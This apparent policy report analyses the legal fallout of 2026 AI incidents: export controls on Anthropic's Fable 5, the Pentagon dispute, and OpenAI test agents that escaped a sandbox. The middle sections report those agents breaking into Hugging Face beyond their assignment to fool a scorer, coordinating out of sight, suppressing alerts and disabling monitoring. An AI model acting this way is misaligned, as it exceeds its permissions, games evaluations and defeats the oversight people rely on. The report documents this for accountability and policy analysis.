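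A control on dangerous answers would have matched the government's concern more closely. The regulations define technology as information needed for the "development", "production" or "use" of an item, and instructions for attacking a network might qualify if they relate to controlled hacking tools. Rozenshtein thought this argument could even support a precautionary ban on all foreign access if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers. The legal question would then depend on whether the filters were reliable, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein concluded that the government had a plausible legal framework.

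The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful than Rozenshtein's analysis, partly because of timing. Rozenshtein published on June 15, when he had to guess at the legal basis, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter the next day. Lutnick had put the licence requirement on the models themselves, without mentioning any category of answer or any controlled item that the answers might help someone build. The letter therefore rested on the theory that remote use alone is an export, which both writers doubted.

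### Is a reply from a chatbot a release?

For foreigners inside the United States, the order depends on the meaning of "release". Under the regulations, technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in speech or writing. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. A Fable 5 user types a question and reads a reply, which does not reveal the model's weights, design or source code.

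The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will cite distillation in response. In distillation, a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough replies can transfer much of a model's ability, access to the model looks like a slow transfer of the technology.

But BIS has dealt with a similar problem before. The deemed-export rule covers the source code that programmers write and excludes object code, the translated version that a computer runs, even though a determined expert can sometimes turn object code back into something like the original. The comparison is convincing for a student who asks Fable 5 a few questions. It is less convincing for a customer who sends millions of queries to copy the model, but Commerce could name such a customer in a much narrower letter.

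Applying export controls to users abroad raises a different difficulty. Lutnick's letter also covered "sending or taking" the models out of the country, but the weights did not move and only the models' answers crossed the border. BIS told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since, and Mayer Brown found them still on the BIS website after the letter was issued.

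The essay makes a weaker argument against the order when it suggests that Anthropic might have used an exception for published software because so many people had access to Fable 5. That exception covers software people can freely obtain and pass on, but Anthropic's customers could use the model and never had a copy.

The government might have tried the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers some services as well as goods and was the basis of Trump's tariffs. The Treasury already uses it to bar companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the act exempts "informational materials", which made Bullock and colleagues cautious in 2024, and it has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

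### Why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering this problem with chips. Chinese companies that could not buy them could rent them over the internet, and BIS did not treat that remote use as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 law to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

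Mayer Brown reads the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the authority it relied on in its June letter. That is a fair point but not decisive, because only one chamber had passed the bill, and Congress sometimes legislates to settle a doubt without conceding that the agency lacked the power. A court would probably give more weight to BIS's own record, because consistency counts under *Skidmore* and BIS had held the opposite position since 2009.

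A lawsuit nearly tested these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal district court in Washington on June 23. It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and that the model counted as informational material. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said that every company building on American AI still faced the threat of sudden disruption.

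The next company to challenge an export control will also have a hard time. Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on how agencies make rules and how people can contest them, so a company generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution. A developer that wants its model back within weeks also has more to gain from negotiating, as Anthropic did, than from suing. Commerce's reading of "export" may therefore last simply because no court rules on it.

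### Questions from both chambers

Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Among other things, they asked whether Commerce had followed the process in section 4817, whether other public models had the same abilities, when officials had first told Anthropic of their concern, and what the company had to do to get the restriction lifted.

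In July, Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

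Five Democratic senators followed with a letter on August 4 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They accepted that officials may have been responding to real security concerns, but asked which agency decides that a model is too risky, how a company can present evidence or appeal, and what legal authority officials have when they threaten an export control to get changes to a model. The last question applies to Anthropic's new filter, which no regulation required.

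The missing standard affects other developers. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests the government might use. It could restrict a model only if the model gives an adversary something that other models do not, which was in effect Anthropic's defence. Or it could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The second test is easier to apply and lets officials act before an ability has spread, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. One official told Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first. The government has not explained how a company would measure that level.

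Export law governs who may receive a technology, not how safe it must be. Lutnick's letter set no test for Fable 5 to pass and did not order Anthropic to fix the bypass. Americans lost access to the model only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer with a reliable nationality check could have obeyed the order and kept selling an unrepaired model to more than 300 million people. Export law let the government act about a day after Amazon's warning, but the government obtained the improved safeguard through bargaining.

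Officials have since presented that speed as an advantage. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore Executive Order 14409, Trump's voluntary scheme for testing models before release. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael cited earlier limits on exporting encryption as a precedent. That precedent is awkward because courts in the 1990s struck down some of those limits as restrictions on speech.

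The threat may well make developers more cooperative. It could also make them more guarded, because a company that reports a weakness in its own model now has reason to fear how the government will use the report. Abroad, a British member of parliament said hospitals and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, and French politicians cited the episode as a reason not to depend on American AI.

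### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had begun months before. The Pentagon wanted contract terms that would let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not agree without assurances that the military would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using its AI in their military work.

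The Pentagon based that designation on two laws that Congress wrote to protect government systems from sabotage, such as a hidden function in a foreign-made component. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 (Adamson, 2026, *Anthropic and Law Firms That Fought Back Against Trump Administration Got Rewarded*).

| Statute | Whose sabotage counts as a risk | Result |
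|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252, which began as a 2011 defence law | "An adversary" | In August 2026 a federal court in California found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713, passed in 2018 | "Any person" | On September 25, 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one |

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both results. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A supplier that objects to a mission could alter or withdraw the model, and a commander has good reason to worry about that. The 2018 law is also easier to apply to an American company than the older law is, because it uses the broad phrase "any person".

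Nearly every AI developer can influence its models, because developers update them after delivery and often run them on their own or a partner's servers. If that ability is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon can exclude any supplier it distrusts without finding anything wrong with the product. The dispute looks more like a failed contract negotiation than sabotage. Both statutes also require officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the Pentagon could have bought a different company's model. However, a military that already depends on a supplier can't always replace it quickly.

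The designation made it harder to judge the government's motives in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, while Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Rozenshtein considered the designation legally dubious but the export order at least plausible. So far the designation has survived in one court and failed in another, and no court has ruled on the export order.

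The two judgments can both stand because the courts reviewed separate decisions under separate laws, so Anthropic's victory in California does not remove the designation under the 2018 act. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Michael said that month that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion. The September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

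## Which agency answers when AI agents act on their own, July–December 2026

The government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 because officials feared what people might do with it. Less than two weeks after they lifted the controls, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. (An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction.) No federal agency had clear responsibility for such an attack. State attorneys general responded most forcefully, using consumer-protection statutes and an 1872 California nuisance law.

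### Loss of control, misuse and product failure

In a loss of control, the people responsible for an AI system cannot readily correct or stop it. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm, as when a criminal asks a model to write an attack. In a product failure, the system does its assigned job badly, like the loan tool that counted only one of the nurse's two salaries. By contrast, a system that escapes control may do its job extremely well, but by means that nobody approved.

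These differences matter in law. In a misuse case, prosecutors can try to prove the culprit's intent. When a product fails, there is usually a customer who can complain, and often a regulator for that industry. When an agent attacks a stranger on its own, there may be no person who intended the attack and no customer to complain.

The July attack was a limited loss of control. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it noticed, but by then agents had been reaching the internet for eleven days. A company can't stop an agent it isn't watching, so weak monitoring can cause a loss of control even when the off switch works. That makes it more worrying that, as OpenAI reported in October, agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

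### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Between July 11 and July 13, agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in a version with more safeguards. The other, which carried out most of the intrusion, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

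OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Some agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but took part anyway.

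In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

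Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19. On July 20, OpenAI connected the two events and told Hugging Face, and on July 21 it told the public. OpenAI accepts that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Another victim, the Australian government, waited much longer to learn of a breach. It did not hear until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October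 2026).

### A hacking law that depends on intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and take information from it. A person who did what the agents did would almost certainly face charges. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached.

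A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job, partly because the employee has a guilty mind. Courts have generally treated software as a tool, so prosecutors would need a person at OpenAI who intended the break-in. Justice Department policy also requires them to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit of the department's computer crime section, said he would not consider a charge under the present statute. He also doubted that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

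Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it did not know they would, but that no developer can say so after the second, third or fourth case.

Kajunju's argument is stronger on the facts than on the law. OpenAI had evidence by July 7 that its agents could get out, but knowing that agents might break into something is closer to recklessness than to intent. Under the Act, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and only after prosecutors have shown that the access was intentional. The knowledge was also unevenly shared within OpenAI, which says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

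Bailey therefore seems right about July. Courts do sometimes treat a person who is practically certain of a result as having known it would happen, so a developer that launches thousands of agents after many escapes could be in a worse position. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a jury that the company was nearly certain of a break-in, not merely careless.

The Act also lets victims sue, but not for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. OpenAI could cite that clause if Hugging Face sued under the Act.

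### Unfair practices and incident reports

Some of the experts Johnson interviewed preferred the FTC. Its unfairness test does not require intent, but a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. In *Wyndham*, hackers took hotel customers' payment details, whereas OpenAI's agents took code, credentials and small amounts of data from a technology company. The FTC would have to show how a sandbox that failed to contain agents injured consumers or was likely to.

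A deception case might be easier, since OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under secure conditions. But the FTC would have to show that those assurances were likely to affect consumers' choices. Even if the agency won, it generally could not fine OpenAI for a first violation, and after *LabMD* its order would have to specify how to contain an agent.

Incident-reporting laws have a different problem, because Congress designed them to make victims report. A 2022 statute will require critical infrastructure operators that suffer a serious cyber incident to report it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, once CISA's rule implementing the requirement takes effect. If the statute covers Hugging Face, the company would have to report that someone had broken in.

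OpenAI might have to report too, because on July 19 its agents also took over part of its own research systems. The statute could require it to report that takeover, but not what the agents did to Hugging Face.

State data-breach laws also put the duty to disclose on the business that holds the personal data, and the SEC's rule covers attacks on a listed company's own systems. None of these rules gave OpenAI a deadline for telling the Australian government about Medicare. California's new frontier-AI law does require developers to report certain safety incidents to the state. In Europe, reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the July activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

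### Suing for the damage

Tort law lets an injured party sue for compensation without proving intent. Hugging Face could claim that OpenAI was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, and OpenAI's own report would be useful evidence. A jury could ask why the tests resumed two days after staff found that agents had taken over an internal service.

The main obstacle is that courts often refuse damages for negligence that costs someone money without injuring a person or damaging property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied that principle to businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak emptied the surrounding neighbourhood. Hugging Face could argue that agents damaged its servers, which it had to repair, but it is unclear how far a court would accept that argument for software.

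Product liability fits even less well. Families and others have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, and a California court is handling several of the suits together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called such claims "untested theories". Those cases at least involve someone using a product, whereas OpenAI had not sold its research model to anyone and Hugging Face was not a customer in the test.

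A plaintiff could also ask for strict liability, which courts apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and which makes the defendant liable even if it was careful. The doctrine would fit a developer that deliberately removes safeguards to test hacking ability, but judges have been slow to extend it to new activities.

The plaintiffs in one private lawsuit also want the court to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, quotes their claim that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The claim is less settled than the word "agents" suggests, because in law an agent is normally a person who agrees to act for someone else. The plaintiffs will probably need to show that OpenAI itself was at fault.

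### Fifteen states and a Senate subcommittee

On August 4, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve every record of the attack (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They particularly wanted any notes an agent had left for "future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. The Pennsylvania Attorney General, a member of the group, said in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI had kept the model mainly responsible in-house. The difference matters because releasing a product is usually what brings it under consumer law.

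Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI later in August to find out whether the company's safety controls and oversight had violated state consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California served its own subpoena at the end of September as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware had opened an investigation by early November (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

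Delaware and California also have an older connection to OpenAI, because it began as a charity and attorneys general supervise charities. Both states reviewed its 2025 restructuring into a more conventional business. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025), California's attorney general said the state had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Charity law thus gave two states a say over the safety of a frontier developer, but only because OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity. It would not help with a developer that had always been an ordinary company.

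Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on September 9. He requested internal communications by October 1 and complained that OpenAI had given the outside investigators too little information. He also asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. A Senate inquiry can uncover facts and embarrass a company, but it cannot fine OpenAI or order it to change a sandbox.

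Federal agencies have said much less publicly. The FBI declined to comment in July (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). No federal agency appears to have announced an investigation or charges by early December, though criminal investigations often stay secret for months.

### California's case

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad state laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. The Civil Code of 1872 lets officials stop a public nuisance, roughly a harmful condition that affects a whole community. California wants to apply nuisance law, which nineteenth-century officials used against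 foul smells and blocked roads, to AI research.

In its complaint, the state rejects the idea that the AI went "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI put models it knew to be dangerous into a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state treats the agents as a hazard that OpenAI kept on its premises, like a tank of chemicals. This is a clever way around the problem in the hacking statute, because the state does not have to show that anyone meant to attack Hugging Face.

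According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret without details, because it could include anything from an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page to a group of agents taking over a company's servers. The state says it has asked for those details and that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

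The complaint also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August report, however, says the company's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, the day before Hugging Face confirmed the connection. In both accounts, the break-in was over before OpenAI knew of it.

California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Boone adds that the state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each customer who saw a misleading statement, the total would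 be far larger. The court order matters more than the money for preventing another attack.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing misbehaviour, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. Pointing to other developers with the same problem is a weak defence, and it may even help the state show that the risk was well known. The argument is stronger as an objection to the lawsuit as policy, since a judgment against OpenAI would warn its competitors without giving them a rule to follow.

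The nuisance claim looks like the riskier of the two for the state. A public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people, but the known attacks hit a handful of organisations, so California relies heavily on the danger to everyone who uses a connected computer. Courts also disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. A California appeals court accepted a nuisance case against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one over opioids in 2021. Florida's Attorney General made a similar claim in a June 2026 lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT's users, which also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

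The deception claim is more conventional. It could succeed if internal documents show that OpenAI kept describing its testing as secure after staff knew it wasn't. But winning on that claim alone would encourage developers to promise less, because a company can't mislead anyone about testing it never describes.

### Who can require what

The table compares what six bodies can do about a frontier model that its developer is testing internally. "Compulsory" means the developer must comply, and "voluntary" means it may refuse. The states' column uses California law, except where it refers to several states.

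| Function | CAISI | Commerce's export bureau (BIS) | CISA | FTC | Justice Department | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards before release | Voluntary (15 U.S.C. 278h-1) | Absent | Voluntary (6 U.S.C. 659) | Compulsory, for specific unfair or deceptive practices (15 U.S.C. 57a) | Absent | Compulsory in part (frontier-AI laws in some states) |
| See test results | Voluntary (agreements with developers) | Compulsory on request (Defense Production Act, section 705) | Absent | Compulsory on request (15 U.S.C. 46(b)) | Compulsory in a criminal case (grand jury subpoena) | Compulsory on request (Gov. Code 11181) |
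| Receive incident reports without asking | Voluntary (no statute) | Absent | Compulsory for covered victims once the rule is in force (6 U.S.C. 681b); otherwise voluntary (681c) | Absent | Voluntary (no statute) | Compulsory for some incidents (Civ. Code 1798.82; frontier-AI laws) |
| Investigate | Voluntary (agreements with developers) | Compulsory, for exports (50 U.S.C. 4820) | Voluntary (6 U.S.C. 659) | Compulsory (15 U.S.C. 57b-1) | Compulsory (18 U.S.C. 1030(d)) | Compulsory (Gov. Code 11181) |
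| Order correction | Absent | Absent, except as a licence condition | Absent for private companies | Compulsory (15 U.S.C. 45(b)) | Absent, except through a court or a settlement | Compulsory, through a court (Bus. & Prof. Code 17203; Civ. Code 3494) |
| Penalise | Absent | Compulsory, for export violations (50 U.S.C. 4819) | Absent | Compulsory, usually after a company breaks an order or rule (15 U.S.C. 45(l), (m)) | Compulsory, if it proves intent (18 U.S.C. 1030(c)) | Compulsory, through a court (Bus. & Prof. Code 17206) |

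CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models, has no compulsory power in any row of the table. The bodies that can compel a developer need a reason to begin, such as an export, a suspected crime or a misleading statement. BIS and the FTC can demand test results more freely, though BIS would lose this power if the Defense Production Act lapsed. But no statute requires either agency to look for agents that escape control, which leaves an oversight gap in the strict sense at the federal level.

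The states' column looks the strongest, although much of that strength depends on going to court. A state attorney general's office can demand thousands of agent transcripts, but because its staff are mainly lawyers, it may struggle to work out from them what went wrong.

METR and Redwood had the expertise but depended on OpenAI's permission. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, excluded its earlier incidents and its own response, and could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues praise the access they received, which included six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also write that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing.

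The need to stay welcome is a serious weakness in any investigation by invitation, even an honest one. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can legally demand evidence, so it does not need to stay welcome at an airline. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes, including whether particular training runs had taught the agents to misbehave (The Decoder). Such an investigation would need deeper access than outsiders had in July, and nobody can currently force a developer to grant it for that purpose.

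### Liability afterwards or prevention beforehand

One view is that general law already works. Nobody in 2025 knew enough to write a sensible rule about hundreds of agents cooperating in secret, and a detailed sandbox standard might have missed the flaw the agents used. The law of negligence and unfair practices applies to new methods without amendment. OpenAI also had strong reasons to fix the problem before any court ordered it to. By July 25 it had stopped all work with the research model, and it later tightened network access. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that staff will now receive an alert within 30 minutes when monitors detect a problem, and that work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it.

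Critics slightly overstate the point when they say this kind of law comes too late because it can't require a company to prevent an escape during internal testing. California is asking for an order about such testing, and the FTC may act before anyone is injured. But an official has to know that the tests are dangerous, and OpenAI had no general federal duty to tell anyone about the warning signs in May and June. A court order would also bind only OpenAI, and it would come after the incident.

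Lawsuits work reasonably well for damage like Hugging Face's, which a developer can pay for and engineers can repair. They would work much less well if agents shut down a hospital network or the developer could not regain control, because compensation can't undo some harms and a company can't pay more than it is worth. Anyone content with general law has to assume that the first few failures will be small enough to learn from. That was true in July, but partly by luck, since the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of trying to do damage.

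A reporting duty would be a modest alternative to requiring a licence for testing. If a rule like NHTSA's five-day deadline for serious crashes had covered OpenAI's alert of June 27, the government would have received a report by July 2, nine days before agents began breaking into Hugging Face. An official would still have had to recognize why the alert mattered, which OpenAI's staff had failed to do.

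## New laws and pledges that assign responsibility for frontier AI, 2025–2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California and the European Union already had laws written for frontier AI models, and New York had one that would take effect in January 2027. The US federal government relied on voluntary reviews and, from September, on a pledge signed by six companies. Only the European regulator can order a developer to fix a model or take it off the market without first going to court.

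### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its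 developer or user.

Unlike most sector law, SB 53 also applies to models that a developer keeps for its own use. The developer's framework must address the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to that office, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. Agents that take over a stranger's servers, as OpenAI's did, usually wouldn't qualify under that category. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant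 to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law therefore leaves out many of the near misses that officials would most want to know about to prevent the first serious accident.

The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services cannot order a developer to repair a model or stop a test. Each company writes the framework it has to follow, so a company that promises little faces less risk of a penalty.

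New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a wider definition of a safety incident. It would have included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have fit the July attack much better. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced much of the text with California's definitions.

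New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. It also kept higher penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The choice makes some sense because the department's examiners are used to demanding records from large companies, and since 2017 it has required financial firms to report cyberattacks within 72 hours.

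### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted AI systems by their use, much as American sector law does, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations. Since August 2025, every provider of a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

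Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test the model, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office.

Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that turns these general duties into specific steps. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the code defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Even if nobody is hurt, signatories must send a first report within two days if their model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including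 one in which it copies its own weights out.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still meet its duties under the Act and show how it does so without the Code.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone by early December. This is weak evidence of how strict it will be, because it must give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine.

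The EU AI Act is weakest on models that never go on the market. It exempts research and testing before release, so a developer could argue that it has no obligations to the AI Office for an experimental model it never intends to sell. California's SB 53 covers internal use more clearly but gives officials far less power to intervene.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed his main order on frontier models on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a review that works like this:

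1. The National Security Agency (NSA) develops a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and its director decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building has reached that level.
3. If it has, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
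4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences first.

The NSA is well qualified to judge hacking ability, and it has good reason to keep the test secret. But the review measures what a model *can* do, not whether it stays under control. A model that hacks only on instruction could get the same score as one that hacks unprompted whenever that is useful. The order also gives officials no power to delay a model that worries them.

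The order states that its section on this review does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release, but this does not limit powers under other statutes. Ten days after signing the order, and before the voluntary framework was due, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5.

The administration then kept the framework confidential. In September a coalition of policy groups asked Trump to publish it, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation posted (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The request seems reasonable, since the government can publish the terms for access and how it picks partners without revealing the NSA's test questions. Early access to a powerful model is also commercially valuable, and competitors who were not chosen cannot know why.

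### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended). An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent board committee will receive the results and see that the company fixes any problems.

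The first commitment directly addresses loss of control by requiring companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to a series of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta had also disclosed an incident.

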